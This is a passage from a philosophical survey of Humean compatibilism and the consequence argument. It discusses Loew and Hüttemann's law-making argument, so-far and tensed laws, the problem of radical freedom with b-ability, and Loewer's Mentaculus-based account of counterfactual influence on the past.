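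Loew and Hüttemann begin with a *transfer principle*. If one fact is up to us, and it is a difference-making ground of another, then the other is up to us too. A ground makes a difference if the remaining grounds would not be enough without it. Suppose a candidate needs three votes and gets exactly three, including yours. Your raised hand is a difference-making ground of her election, and you could have stopped her from winning by keeping it down. If she had received ten votes, yours would still have been one of the grounds, but the other nine would have been enough, so her election would not have been up to you. Loew and Hüttemann support the principle by comparing it with causation. If it is up to you whether to throw a stone, and the throw alone makes the difference to whether a window breaks, then it is up to you whether the window breaks.

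Their other premise, *law-making*, says that our actions are among the difference-making grounds of the deterministic laws. They explain it with an imaginary law, L, which says that whenever you are in a state of type S, you raise your hand a certain time later. You are in such a state three times in the history of the world (S1, S2 and S3), and each time you raise your hand (H1, H2 and H3). Seven facts together make L true: the three states, the three hand-raisings, and the fact that there are no other states of type S. The argument depends on what happens when one of these facts is missing.

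| Facts in place | Is L true? |
|---|---|
| All seven | Yes |
| All except H2 | No, because no raised hand follows S2 |
| S1, S3, H1, H3, and no other state of type S | Yes, with two instances instead of three |

The row without H2 shows that H2 is a difference-making ground of L. A universal generalisation is false if it has even one exception, so your hand-raising makes a difference to L even if L has billions of other instances.

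Loew and Hüttemann consider an objection based on the last row. When we ask what would have been true if something had not happened, we normally hold the laws fixed. If L still holds and H2 does not occur, then S2 cannot have occurred either. That leaves two states and two raised hands, so L is true without H2. They reply that we cannot hold a law fixed while asking what makes it true, because then nothing would count as making a difference to it. To test whether H2 is a difference-making ground, they say, we have to remove it and leave everything else in place, even if the result violates the laws.

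Real laws concern quantities such as mass and charge, not hands, and a raised hand consists in many particles being in certain places. Loew and Hüttemann therefore add another principle, that if something is up to us, then at least one of the facts that fully ground it is up to us. You could not keep your hand from going up without changing where some of its particles are. So if raising your hand is up to you, some facts about the particles are up to you, and these facts help to make the physical laws true.

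They claim only that L's *truth* is up to you if your action is. Whether L is a law also depends on whether it belongs to the best system. But the fixity of the laws is a premise about truth, so this is enough. The two premises give the following argument:

1. If a fact is up to us and is a difference-making ground of another fact, the other fact is up to us.
2. Our actions are difference-making grounds of the deterministic laws that cover them.
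3. So if our actions are up to us, those laws are up to us.

### Does this refute the consequence argument?

The conclusion is a conditional, and it would be true even if nobody could ever have done otherwise. As Hüttemann says when he restates the argument, it doesn't show that Fred could have skipped breakfast, or that the fixity of the laws is false. He and Loew claim that, for a Humean, the consequence argument is "dialectically ineffective", meaning that it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept its conclusion. If the laws are not up to us, then by the transfer principle nothing that makes a difference to them is up to us. For a Humean, that includes our actions. So someone who assumes the fixity of the laws has already assumed that our actions are not up to us, which the argument was supposed to prove.

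The complaint must be that the premise about the laws establishes the conclusion by itself, since the premises of every valid argument together imply its conclusion. That premise is not quite enough by itself, because the transfer principle has exceptions. Suppose again that a candidate gets exactly the three votes she needs and that one is yours, but this time a colleague has resolved to vote for her if you don't. Your vote is still a difference-making ground, since the other two would not be enough without it. Yet the election is not up to you, because your colleague would have voted for her if you hadn't. The principle holds only if the other grounds would have stayed in place had you acted differently.

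The other relevant ground of L is S2. A compatibilist who keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary will say that if you had not raised your hand, S2 would not have occurred and L would still have been true. On her view, your action is up to you and L is not. Loew and Hüttemann's conclusion therefore depends on the fixity of the past, or something close to it. Their opponent in this debate accepts that premise, so they are entitled to use it against him, but the fixity of the laws alone does not imply their conclusion.

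Beebee and Mele's conditional, that the laws are up to us if our actions are, does not depend on a Humean theory of laws when we hold the past fixed. In van Inwagen's argument, H describes the distant past, and under determinism H and the laws entail that Fred eats toast. If Fred had skipped breakfast and H had still been true, some law would have been false, whether or not laws govern. Everyone in the debate can therefore accept the conditional, given determinism and a fixed past. Van Inwagen infers that our actions are not up to us, while Beebee and Mele infer that the laws are up to us.

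The Humean account affects which inference is more reasonable. Someone who believes in governing laws has a reason to think the laws are not up to Fred that is independent of his breakfast, because the laws come from something his breakfast doesn't affect, such as a relation between properties. A Humean has no such reason, so if she is told that a law covering Fred's breakfast is not up to him, she can ask why, and any answer has to include a reason to think that his breakfast is not up to him.

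An incompatibilist could still point to van Inwagen's engineer, whose failure to build the spaceship seems to show that at least one law is not up to us, whatever laws are. But the consequence argument requires that the laws covering Fred's choice are not up to us, and the engineer's failure is not evidence that Fred was unable to skip breakfast, which he presumably does from time to time. The Humean can say that some laws are not up to us because the facts that make them true are not up to us.

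So the argument removes the reason most people have for accepting one premise of the consequence argument, but it does not refute the consequence argument, and it leaves an undecided Humean undecided about free will. It is still useful because, as Cyr and Gilley observe, many philosophers think that denying the fixity of the laws or the fixity of the past means giving up too much, since both seem to limit the alternatives we really have. If Loew and Hüttemann are right, a Humean has already given up most of what she would lose by denying the fixity of the laws, because she accepts that laws depend on events.

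The argument also fits Beebee and Mele's version of compatibilism better than Lewis's. In the argument, your keeping your hand down is the exception that makes L false. On Lewis's account, the stray neurons would have made a law false before you acted, whereas in Beebee and Mele's alternatives, nothing departs from actual history until the choice itself.

Non-Humeans cannot use it, because they reject law-making. For Armstrong, the instances depend on the law. Hüttemann mentions two unusual ways a non-Humean might make room for our contribution. Laws might hold because of the powers of things, and some of the relevant powers might be traits of character we form ourselves. Or a law might rest partly on necessity and partly on facts that are up to us. He doubts anyone has defended either. Merlussi (2017), in *Laws of Nature and Free Will*, also finds that laws can be up to us on a Humean view,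 but not in any sense if they come from powers. He thinks a believer in powers can still defend free will by holding that the laws do not cover everything that happens.

Hüttemann came to think that the Humean gains nothing overall. He asks how laws could stop Fred from doing something absurd if they cannot stop him from skipping breakfast.

### Is Pat's world really deterministic?

In *Humean Laws, Humean-law Compatibilism, and the Consequence Argument*, Mickelson rejects an assumption that Beebee and Mele share with many of their critics. She argues that the consequence argument was never properly aimed at Humean-law compatibilists, and that they have no special way to show that it is unsound. Van Inwagen describes the traditional doctrine of determinism as a metaphysical one. Mickelson thinks he failed to capture it when he translated it into symbolic logic, and that this failure produced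 the "paradoxical notion of Humean determinism".

Beebee and Mele concede part of this. They say that determinism does not require the past and the laws to determine the future in any metaphysical sense, and that in Pat's world the past and the laws do not do so. If "determinism" means that earlier events and laws *make* later events happen, then Pat's world is not deterministic, and Humean compatibilists do not reconcile freedom with determinism by showing that Fred is free in it.

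But the formal version of the argument does apply to Pat's world. Its first line is only that the past and the laws entail what Fred does, which is true there. If the argument were sound as van Inwagen wrote it, Fred could not have skipped breakfast, so a Humean has to answer it. Mickelson's complaint is more persuasive about the argument's premises than about its target. People tend to grant that the laws are not up to us because they are thinking of laws that make things happen. Nahmias's comparison of Humean laws with a description that includes future votes also suggests this.

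The disagreement is partly about what people fear in determinism. Someone who learns that physicists have found deterministic equations for the particles in her brain may worry even if she has no theory of what laws are. Humean compatibilists can explain why those equations need not leave her without a choice. But if she worries that something makes her act as she does, they can only reply that, on their view, nothing of that kind exists.

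### Laws that stop at the present

A critic could also accept everything Beebee and Mele say about the future and look for laws that do not involve it. Hetherington (2006), in *So-Far Incompatibilism and the So-Far Consequence Argument*, proposes *so-far laws*. The so-far laws at a given moment are the regularities that would have been the laws if the world had ended then. They are as objective as any Humean laws, and Pat's laws are the so-far laws at the world's last moment. When Fred is deciding, the so-far laws lie wholly in the past.

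Hetherington then rewrites the consequence argument with so-far laws in place of laws. *So-far determinism* is the thesis that the past and the so-far laws entail what happens now. If it is true, Fred's act follows from the distant past and the so-far laws. Neither is up to him, so his act is not up to him. The same substitution works in Finch and Warfield's three-line version. Beebee and Mele cannot answer by denying that the laws are fixed, because nobody can now do anything about a regularity that concerns only what has already happened. Hetherington thinks that a Humean should care more about this argument than about the original, because whether Fred is free to act depends on whether the world as it stands allows him to, and what comes later is irrelevant.

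The difficulty is the premise that so-far determinism is true. The two rows of cells are alike up to cell 12, with every third cell dark. If both rows had stopped there, the best summary of each would have been that a cell is dark if and only if its number is a multiple of three. So at cell 12 the rows have the same past and the same so-far law, yet cell 13 is light in one and dark in the other. The past and the so-far law therefore do not entail the colour of the next cell.

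The same problem arises for any so-far law. If the law is only the claim that all Fs *up to now* have been Gs, the next F cannot affect its truth, but it does not entail that the next F will be a G. If it is the claim that all Fs, past and future, are Gs, it does entail this, but its truth depends on what the next F does, so Beebee and Mele can deny that it is fixed. Neither reading gives Hetherington a law that Fred cannot affect and that also settles what he eats.

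Hetherington, who says he wants to develop his version of incompatibilism rather than defend it, discusses this problem in a long note. He agrees that a Humean has good reason to reject so-far determinism, but thinks this also counts against Humean compatibilism, because he takes such a compatibilist to believe that a past we can do nothing about necessitates our present actions. Beebee and Mele's compatibilist instead thinks that Fred's breakfast follows from the past together with laws that cover all of history, including his breakfast. The failure of so-far determinism supports her view, because it confirms that in a Humean world nothing that is already over ever entails what someone does next.

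### Does the future already exist?

Beebee and Mele describe Humean laws as unwritten until the world is over, which suggests that the future does not exist yet. But most Humeans, including Lewis, are eternalists. They think that past, present and future events are equally real, just as near and distant places are, and that "now", like "here", only marks where the speaker is. On this view, the whole mosaic exists, including its future tiles. Philosophers call this a block universe.

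Andrei Buckareff argued in 2019 that Humean compatibilism is untenable in a deterministic universe if eternalism is true, so whether it is tenable depends on which theory of time is right. Backmann, in *I Tensed the Laws and the Laws Won*, gives a reason to take this seriously. If the block of past, present and future events is already there, with Fred's toast in it and the laws depending on it, he thinks it makes no real difference to say that some events have not happened yet or the laws are not yet fixed. There was never a stage at which things could go either way. Beebee and Mele say they take no stand on whether laws are timelessly true, and Backmann thinks they should. Beebee later told him that she had not meant to presuppose that eternalism is false.

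In a block universe, tomorrow's toast exists, but Fred is still the one who eats it. Yesterday's toast exists too, and its existence doesn't show that he had to eat it. The same is true of tomorrow's. If the mere reality of a future event took away a person's power to prevent it, nobody in a block universe would have any choice, even if the laws left many possibilities open, and the consequence argument would be unnecessary. *Libertarian freedom in an eternalist world?* notes that students sometimes worry about this and that several philosophers have briefly expressed the same worry, but argues that they are mistaken. The worry is about freedom and time in general and has no special bearing on Humean laws.

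Loew and Hüttemann don't mention time in their argument. H2 helps to make L true whether H2 is past, present or future, just as a cell's colour helps to make a rule about its row true even if we look at the whole row at once. Eternalism instead threatens the image of laws that someone has yet to write, and the idea that it would be peculiar for Pat to wait and see. Loew and Hüttemann had already given Humeans another reason not to rely on that idea.

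Some Humeans would rather give up eternalism. Hüttemann coined the name *open-future Humeanism* for their view, in a paper arguing against it. Backmann defends a version based on the *growing block* theory of time, on which the past and present are real, the future is not, and new events come into existence as time passes. Backmann distinguishes this kind of openness from indeterminism. The laws could be probabilistic in an eternal block, where every future event is already real, and the future would be open in a growing block even if every regularity turned out to have no exceptions.

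If Humean laws depend on the whole of history, and history is incomplete, then there are no laws yet. If time never ends, there never will be any. Physicists would have no laws to discover, and it would not be physically impossible for anything to go faster than light. Backmann's solution is to put laws in the past and present tense, so that a law has the form "It has always been the case that Fs are Gs, and Fs are Gs now." These *tensed laws* closely resemble Hetherington's so-far laws, but Backmann uses them to keep the future open, while Hetherington uses his to argue that we are not free.

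A future is then physically possible at a given time if the laws up to that time would continue to hold in it. Something physically impossible today could become possible next week, if an event in between breaks a regularity that has held until now. Backmann accepts this, and also that nothing guarantees that the regularities will continue. But he argues, following Beebee, that believers in necessity are no better off. Armstrong's laws could have been different, so they might change. Bird's properties cannot change their effects, but other properties might replace them.

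Smart (2018), in *True-to-Hume laws and the open-future (or Hypertemporal Humeanism)*, also defends a Humean view on which there are no future facts. On this view, statements about what might or might not happen become true or false only when the time comes. He thinks eternalist Humeans have drifted from Hume, who held that a regularity could cease at any moment. Like Backmann, he admits that induction is a problem for this view but thinks it is an equal problem for Lewis's.

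The growing block seems to need a single present moment for the whole universe, which is hard to reconcile with special relativity. Critics also ask how we could know that we are at the growing edge rather than in the past. It is also hard to explain how predictions can be true, because nothing exists yet to make them true. Backmann suggests treating a prediction as a conditional about what will happen if the laws remain stable, or allowing that some statements are neither true nor false.

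Even if these problems have solutions, an open future is of little use to a compatibilist. Backmann points out that tensed laws never entail anything about what happens next. When Fred chooses his breakfast, then, the past and the laws do not entail that he will eat toast, and the consequence argument does not apply. But this is because determinism, in the argument's sense, is false at that time, so Fred's freedom would not have to be compatible with it. Backmann recognised this and titled his 2013 book on the subject *Humean Libertarianism*. A Humean who wants to say that Fred's world was deterministic and that he could still have skipped breakfast needs laws that cover all of history. She can most easily say that such laws exist on the morning he eats if she is an eternalist about time.

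## If laws do not constrain us, why can we not do anything at all?

Beebee and Mele argued that Fred could have skipped breakfast because doing so was consistent with everything that had happened until then, and Humean laws did not constrain him any further. But leaping over Manchester Town Hall in a single bound was also consistent with everything that had happened until then, and only the laws exclude it. If the laws don't prevent Fred from skipping breakfast, it is hard to see how they prevent him from making the leap.

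Beebee and Mele accept that, on the Humean account of laws, Fred was able to jump over the Town Hall and move his arm faster than light in the same sense in which he was able to skip breakfast. They know that many readers will take this to refute the account. Hüttemann calls the difficulty the problem of radical freedom.

Libertarians don't have this problem. As Beebee points out, they can say that the past and the laws leave open whether an agent raises her hand, but not whether she raises it faster than light. In a deterministic world the past and the laws leave neither open, so a compatibilist has to explain the difference in some other way.

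### Two rockets

Beebee and Mele look for an answer in a story about two amateur inventors, Rocky and Emmy, who each build a miniature rocket to clear the Town Hall. A judge examines how both rockets work and decides that Rocky's can do it and Emmy's can't. An accident destroys both before anyone launches them. The judge may still have been right, even if their world is deterministic, but that depends on what "can" means.

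| What "can" requires | Can Rocky's rocket clear the roof? | Can Emmy's? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the past and the laws | No | No |
| Consistency with the past and logic | Yes | Yes |
| That it would clear the roof if somebody launched it nearby | Yes | No |

The past and the laws entail that nobody ever launches either rocket, so neither can clear the roof on the strictest test. Both can on the loosest test, because nothing in the past logically prevents Emmy's weak rocket from clearing it. Only the conditional test gives the same answer as the judge.

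Beebee and Mele draw a similar distinction for people. An agent has the *bare actional possibility* of doing something if her doing it is consistent with the past and the laws of logic. Fred has this possibility for eating toast, eating cake and clearing the Town Hall. *B-ability*, which they define for fairly simple bodily actions, is more demanding. An agent is b-able to perform such an action straightaway if and only if she has the bare actional possibility of deciding to perform it straightaway and would perform it if she decided to.

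To find out what Fred is b-able to do, they use a theory of counterfactuals like Lewis's and count miracles. Fred is sitting at his breakfast table with his arm at rest. In the closest world where he decides to raise it, a small divergence miracle occurs just before the decision. After that everything follows our laws, and the arm goes up. So Fred is b-able to raise his arm.

Now suppose Fred decides to move his arm faster than light. A world where he fails needs only the small miracle before the decision, while a world where he succeeds needs another miracle to get the arm past the speed of light. The world with one miracle is closer to ours, so if Fred decided to do this, he would fail. He is therefore not b-able to do it, although he has the bare actional possibility.

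Beebee and Mele say that whether Humeanism implies that people can jump over the Eiffel Tower "all depends which kind of ability you have in mind". They think it is harmless to say that everyone has the bare possibility of doing so, which amounts to little more than the Humean denial that the past necessitates the future.

They also suggest that perhaps nobody can decide to do something she is convinced she cannot do, or is convinced there is no reason to do. If these are truths about what deciding *is*, they count as laws of logic in a broad sense. In that case Fred, who knows some physics, could not even decide to outrun light.

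### Does the argument give anyone an ability?

Loew and Hüttemann think their version of Humean compatibilism avoids the problem. Its conclusion is only a conditional, so it doesn't by itself establish that anyone can do anything. We have independent reasons to think that Fred could have skipped breakfast, since people often do. The argument shows only that these reasons still hold once we learn that his skipping it would have made a law false. A parallel argument about outrunning light would need independent reasons to think that somebody can do that, and there are none.

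This is a good answer to the charge that the argument proves too much, but it doesn't explain why nobody can outrun light. The obvious explanation is that doing so would be contrary to a law, and Humean compatibilists seem to have given up that explanation by saying that laws can be up to us.

Loew and Hüttemann reply that whether a law that is up to us can still limit us depends on how laws limit people. If laws limited us by being necessary, a law that someone could make false would not limit her, because it would not be necessary. But Humean laws are not necessary in this way. If they limit us, it must be because they belong to the best system and are therefore more informative than other regularities. A generalisation that someone could have made false may still belong to the best summary of what happens, so a Humean law can be up to us and still limit us.

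They admit that they do not know how being informative could give a regularity this power, and they call the worry serious. It would also face a Humean with no interest in free will, so they don't count it against Humean compatibilism in particular. Still, a Humean compatibilist needs an answer, because the view depends on saying what laws do and don't do to us.

One quick answer is that people can do only what happens in some world with our laws. Loew and Hüttemann object that we could just as well say that people can do only what happens in some world with exactly as many elephants as ours. That would be absurd, and the quick answer doesn't explain why laws should limit what people can do when the number of elephants does not.

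A Humean also cannot simply use her account of explanation to explain the limits on what we can do. A pattern may explain why a flame is yellow by showing where the flame fits in it, but it is much less obvious how fitting into a pattern could keep Fred on the ground.

### How a summary could limit what people can do

B-ability suggests a better answer. On that account, Fred's limit is a fact about what would happen if he decided to jump, and no law constrains him. Laws still matter because the closest worlds where he decides to jump depart from our laws as little as possible.

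Knowing the number of elephants does not tell us how high Fred would rise if he jumped, but knowing how bodies of his weight and strength move does. The best system includes such regularities because they cover so many cases. This makes sense of Loew and Hüttemann's idea that laws limit us by being informative. Whether we are unable to do something depends largely on what would happen if we decided to do it, and laws are the best guide to that.

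A critic will say that this explains only why we *consult* laws when we judge what people can do, not what brings Fred back down. A Humean can cite his weight and the pull of the earth, but if the critic asks what makes bodies with weight fall, the Humean can cite only the pattern. The Humean also relies on a ranking of possible worlds that treats laws as important, and the critic may ask what justifies that ranking. The best reply is probably the practical one that people who ranked worlds by the number of elephants instead would keep misjudging which streams they could jump.

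Believers in governing laws can say that the laws stop Fred, which seems more satisfying. But *Constraint Accounts of Laws* (2025) notes that no philosopher who thinks laws constrain events has defined constraining in more basic terms. If they reply that constraining is itself basic, their explanation also stops at some point, though later than the Humean's.

### The newspaper and the slide

In *The Problem of Radical Freedom*, Hüttemann uses two cases to argue that a Humean cannot both escape the consequence argument and explain why there are things we cannot do.

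A father is reading a newspaper beside his four-year-old son when the boy trips over a stone and hurts himself. The father goes on reading, and we blame him because we assume that he could have stopped and helped. In another case, a father is on his way down a long playground slide when his son trips over a stone and hurts himself. We don't blame this father for failing to help at once, because he couldn't stop sliding.

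Suppose that deterministic laws cover both fathers, and that we may blame people only if they could have done otherwise. Someone who believes in governing laws can easily excuse the father on the slide, because gravity and his position necessitated his sliding. But the laws also necessitated the other father's reading, so the consequence argument seems to excuse him as well. The Humean can blame the father with the newspaper, since nothing necessitated his reading on, but she has trouble excusing the father on the slide, since nothing necessitated his sliding on either.

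Pointing out that a conditional argument confers no abilities does not help the Humean much here. The Humean can say that we never assumed the father on the slide could stop, so nothing follows about whether the laws of motion are up to him. Hüttemann grants this, but asks why stopping was not up to this father when putting down the newspaper was up to the other. The Humean can't answer that a basic necessity constrained one father but not the other.

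The Humean can, however, call an event necessary in a derivative sense if the laws and earlier conditions imply it. The mosaic determines what the laws are, so this adds nothing to her picture of the world, but it lets her distinguish two kinds of ability. Only basic necessities could take away a *fundamental* ability, and she believes there are none. Laws, causes or counterfactuals can take away a *derivative* ability. The father on the slide has the fundamental ability to stop but lacks the derivative one.

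Hüttemann then asks which ability matters for blame. If the fundamental ability matters, the Humean escapes the consequence argument but has to blame both fathers. If the derivative ability matters, she can excuse the father on the slide, but she is "very much in the same position as the Non-Humean" and faces the consequence argument. Using a different ability for each father would give the verdicts she wants, but Hüttemann sees no difference between the cases to justify this. He concludes, against Ayer, that Humeans have no distinctive advantage in the debate.

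A Humean might defend the switch by saying that the meaning of "could have done otherwise" changes with the context. Kaiserman's *Alternative possibilities in context* examines this kind of reply in connection with Frankfurt's stories about agents who lack alternatives, and finds that it fails despite some early promise. The reply looks even less promising here, because we ask the same question about both fathers for the same purpose, so the context gives us no reason to think the meaning of "could" changes.

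### One ability for both fathers

B-ability seems to give the right verdict in both cases without any switch. If the father with the newspaper had decided to help, he would have put it down and helped. If the father on the slide had decided to stop, he would have kept sliding, because stopping would have taken another miracle besides the one that led to his decision. So only the first father was b-able to help at once.

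Hüttemann thinks that the details of such definitions make no difference, since any derivative ability lets the consequence argument back in, but this is too quick. The argument shows that if determinism is true, no one does otherwise in any world with exactly our past and our laws. It threatens an ability only if having that ability requires doing otherwise in such a world, and b-ability does not require this. Loew (2024), in *Doing Otherwise in a Deterministic World*, argues that the requirement is too strong in any case, because it would count as obstacles to doing otherwise things that have nothing to do with determinism and that intuitively are no obstacle to anyone.

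But the incompatibilist can still raise the old objection to Ayer's conditional by asking whether the father could have decided to help. Beebee and Mele can answer that deciding to help would have been consistent with the past and logic. This answer really is Humean, and Armstrong couldn't give it because he counts the laws as part of the past.

However, B-ability combines the two abilities that Hüttemann distinguished, a fundamental one for deciding and a derivative one for everything that comes after. His question therefore applies to the definition too. Why should mere consistency with the past be enough for a decision when it is not enough for stopping on a slide?

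A third father poses a problem for the view that blame is concerned with the will, so that we need to know only whether the person would have succeeded in acting on a different decision. His son is struggling in a pond, but his phobia of water is so severe that he cannot bring himself to wade in. His deciding to go in is consistent with the past and logic, and if he had decided to, he would have gone in. So he was b-able to go in, and the account gives him no excuse. It also gives Ayer's kleptomaniac no excuse, provided that he would refrain from stealing if he decided to. Beebee and Mele's suggested limits on deciding may excuse the father if he is convinced that he can't go in. But he might be unsure of that, and he certainly sees strong reasons to try.

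They do not offer b-ability as a full account of freedom, and they leave open which further conditions it would need. It is hard to make "can decide" stricter without making it too strict. If a decision had to be consistent with the laws as well as the past, the father with the newspaper could not have decided to help, and by the consequence argument he would have an excuse after all.

Merlussi, defending Lewis, proposes another restriction, that an act is free only if something explains why the agent did it rather than not. Suppose that a decision is itself the divergence miracle. Everything before it matches our world, where the agent decided differently, so nothing explains the difference and the decision is not free. This gives a Humean a reason to deny that anyone can freely break a law, and it suits Lewis, whose miracles normally come before the act. Beebee and Mele cannot accept the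 restriction, because the possible decisions they rely on always follow a past exactly like ours. It would rule out Fred's skipping breakfast as well as his leap over the Town Hall.

A more promising approach is to apply Lewis's late account of ability, on which only robust obstacles make a person unable to act, to decisions as well as movements. The slope of the slide and the phobia are both robust. The first father's absorption in his newspaper may not be, since a slightly louder cry might have got his attention. The account then gives the right verdict in all three cases, using the same sense of "able". It gives no verdict where it is unclear how slight a difference should count, but our judgements about blame are often unclear in those cases too.

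The Humean who takes this route gives up a distinctively Humean answer, because the account doesn't depend on what laws are. A believer in governing laws can adopt it word for word. The general idea behind such replies is that determinism excludes one kind of possibility and free will needs another. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, thinks that philosophers underrate this idea and often mistake it for a conditional analysis. Compatibilists of every sort can accept the general idea too.

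If laws govern, the incompatibilist can object that a fragile cause is as inescapable as a robust one when a law enforces both, so the first father was as helpless as the second. A Humean can reply that nothing enforced either cause. She then needs the distinction between fragile and robust causes to explain why only one father was free to help.

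## Would a different choice have needed a different past?

Beebee and Mele hold the past fixed and say that if Fred had skipped breakfast, the laws would have been different. Other Humeans hold the laws fixed and say that the world would have been different all along, but only in details too small for anyone to notice.

Loewer (2020) gives a reply of this kind in *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus*. He thinks Lewis was on the right track about where the consequence argument goes wrong but relied on a defective account of counterfactuals. Loewer bases his own account on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that explains heat and other large-scale behaviour by the motions of huge numbers of particles. If he is right, physics helps to defend freedom against the argument.

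### The Mentaculus

Loewer and Albert call their theory of the world the Mentaculus. Loewer told Richard Marshall in an interview that the name comes from the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*, in which a character is obsessively writing a book called the Mentaculus, which he describes as a probability map of the world.

The theory relies on the difference between exact and coarse states. An exact state, or microstate, specifies the position and momentum of every particle. A coarse state, or macrostate, specifies only properties such as the temperature and density of each small region. A glass of water at a given temperature could be in any of an enormous number of exact states. The entropy of a coarse state measures how many exact states correspond to it, so a low-entropy state corresponds to comparatively few.

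Loewer, in *Counterfactuals and the second law*, describes the three parts of the theory:

1. The *dynamical laws* settle how exact states change over time. Loewer assumes that they are deterministic.
2. The *Past Hypothesis* is the claim that the universe began in a particular coarse state with very low entropy.
3. The *Statistical Postulate* spreads probability evenly over all the exact states compatible with that beginning.

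The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained why an ice cube melts in warm water by noting that almost all the exact states compatible with its coarse state lead to melted ice. But the dynamical laws work equally well in both directions of time, so almost all of these exact states also come from a past in which the ice formed by itself out of lukewarm water. By the same reasoning, photographs of somebody's childhood would almost certainly be accidental arrangements of ink. The Past Hypothesis removes this problem by excluding every history that doesn't begin as it specifies. Albert compares it to the damp sand that makes a footprint evidence of a walker, and calls it "the mother of all ready conditions".

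Loewer counts all three parts as laws because, he argues, the last two make the best system only slightly less simple and vastly more informative. He doubts that other theories of law can easily treat a restriction on how the world began as a law, especially one that involves probabilities.

In the Mentaculus, the exact state of the world today leaves only one future open, but its coarse state may leave a good chance of rain tomorrow and a good chance of none. Coarse histories branch much more towards the future than towards the past, since they must all have the same beginning and the present contains many records of the past.

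### Loewer's rule for decisions

Loewer treats a decision as an event in the brain that is too small to show up in the coarse state. Several decisions can therefore be compatible with the coarse state of a person's brain, even if the exact state leads to only one of them. On his account, "If she were to decide D, the probability of B would be *x*" is true when *x* is the probability that the Mentaculus assigns to B, given D and the present coarse state of the world. For example, if she were to bet on heads, her chance of winning would be one half.

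This rule does not require a ranking of worlds by similarity, or any divergence miracles. Loewer considers repairing Lewis's ranking by requiring similar worlds to obey the Past Hypothesis, which would exclude Elga's world with the rotten egg. But there may still be a freak world in which Nixon presses the button, no trace of this forms, and a second tiny miracle brings everything back into line with actual history. On Lewis's theory, one such world would make it false that there would have been a nuclear war. On Loewer's rule, it would lower the probability of war only very slightly.

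Loewer also explains why people would care about such counterfactuals. Paul Horwich had complained that Lewis's priorities seem to serve only to give the right answers. Loewer replies that people whose expectations match the probabilities in the Mentaculus are more likely to get what they want. He told the physicist Sean Carroll that thinking about what would have happened grew out of thinking about how to act, and he called the appeal to similarity "a big mistake". Heitmann (2024) has since applied Loewer's analysis to causation.

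### Ruth's vote

An example shows how the rule works. Ruth is in a meeting with her hand half raised, wondering whether to vote. What she does depends on two quantities in her brain, *a* and *b*, which nobody can detect while they stay between −1 and 1. By law, *a* doubles and *b* halves every second. Her hand goes up if *a* reaches 1 and down if *a* reaches −1. This law is deterministic in both directions, since the values at any moment imply the values at every other moment.

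Suppose her decision to raise her hand consists in *a* being positive at noon, and her decision to lower it consists in *a* being negative. In fact *a* is 0.4 at noon, and her hand goes up.

| Moment | What happened | If she had decided to lower her hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds before noon | *a* = 0.0004, *b* = 0.2; hand half raised | *a* = −0.0004, *b* = 0.2; hand half raised |
| Noon | *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.0002; hand half raised | *a* = −0.4, *b* = 0.0002; hand half raised |
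| Two seconds after noon | *a* = 1.6, *b* = 0.00005; hand up | *a* = −1.6, *b* = 0.00005; hand down |

Both histories obey the law throughout, so lowering her hand would not have required any stray neurons to fire. The histories differ at every moment, as they must if the law is deterministic. But nobody could have noticed the difference before noon, and it shrinks the further back we go.

The quantity *b* shows why Loewer needs the Past Hypothesis. If *b* had been 0.5 at noon, nobody could have noticed that either, but ten seconds earlier it would have been 512, and the past would have looked completely different. Elga's egg has the same problem, since a tiny change to the molecules in the pan implies a past in which nobody cracked it. The Past Hypothesis requires the universe to have begun in a certain coarse state. If we similarly require both quantities to have been undetectable ten seconds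 before noon, *b* has to be between −1/1024 and 1/1024 at noon. Only about one in a thousand of the exact states compatible with the coarse state at noon meet this condition, and *a* is positive in half of them and negative in the other half.

On Loewer's rule, the probability of Ruth's hand going up would be 1 if she decided at noon to raise it and 0 if she decided to lower it. The probability that her hand was half raised ten seconds before noon would be 1 either way, so her decision makes a difference to the visible future but not to the visible past.

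### Which premise does Loewer reject?

*Strong Determinism* (2022) contains the two main premises of Loewer's version of the consequence argument. PAST is the claim that I have no influence over the past. This means that no two decisions are possible for me now such that if I made one, the past would have been one way, and if I made the other, it would have been a different, incompatible way. LAWS is the same claim about the laws. The argument combines these premises with determinism and a principle connecting free will with influence.

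Loewer rejects PAST and keeps LAWS. If Ruth had decided to lower her hand, *a* would have been −0.0004 ten seconds earlier instead of 0.0004, and both histories obey the same law. By "the laws" he means the fundamental laws, and by "the past", exact past states. He does not think our decisions make a difference to anything about the past that people normally talk about.

This gives a clear answer to van Inwagen's argument, which begins from a description H of the whole state of the world before there were any people. If H describes that state exactly, then H and the laws entail that Ruth raises her hand, but on Loewer's account H would have been false if she had lowered it. If H describes only the coarse state, then H would still have been true if she had lowered her hand, but H and the laws do not entail what she does. The examples that make the fixity of the past plausible, such as the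 defeat of the Spanish Armada, concern large events that people can remember or record, but we have no firm intuitions about a particle's exact position in 1588.

An incompatibilist can object that this settles what would have been true if Ruth had decided otherwise, but not whether she was able to. PAST concerns decisions that are *possible* for the agent, and the fact that two decisions are compatible with the coarse state of her brain does not show that both are possible for her. In *Counterfactuals and the second law*, Loewer asks the reader to suppose that a person can directly control which decision she makes even if determinism is true, and adds "perhaps this is merely a fiction". The supposition is harmless in that paper, where he is explaining why we influence the future and not the past, but in a debate about free will it is what the two sides disagree about. So Loewer, like Lewis,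 has found a premise that the compatibilist can reject without absurdity, but the argument for rejecting it assumes that Ruth could have lowered her hand.

Loewer's account does make that assumption easier to accept. The prisoner in the locked room cannot get out unless the guard has opened the door, and anyone can see that the guard has not. Ruth's alternative would have required only that *a* had been slightly different, a difference no one could have detected. This fits Lewis's late view that small and fragile preventers do not remove an ability, although Loewer does not rely on it.

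### Influence without control

If Ruth's decision makes a difference to the past, she seems to have a power nobody has. Loewer replies that such influence is not control. A person controls whether something is so only if her deciding that it be so is correlated with its being so, and she knows this or has reason to believe it. Ruth has no idea what *a* was ten seconds before noon, so she could not set out to make it positive. Loewer told Marshall that the correlations between our decisions and the distant past are unknown and useless to us, whereas the correlations with the future are often known and useful.

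Past events that have left no trace seem harder for Loewer to handle. Suppose Atlantis existed but every sign of it has vanished. The present coarse state then makes it very improbable that Atlantis existed, whatever anyone decides. Someone might conclude that a person could wipe out Atlantis by lifting a finger. Loewer answers that lifting the finger does not change the probability that Atlantis existed, whereas a president who lifts a finger might well destroy the world afterwards.

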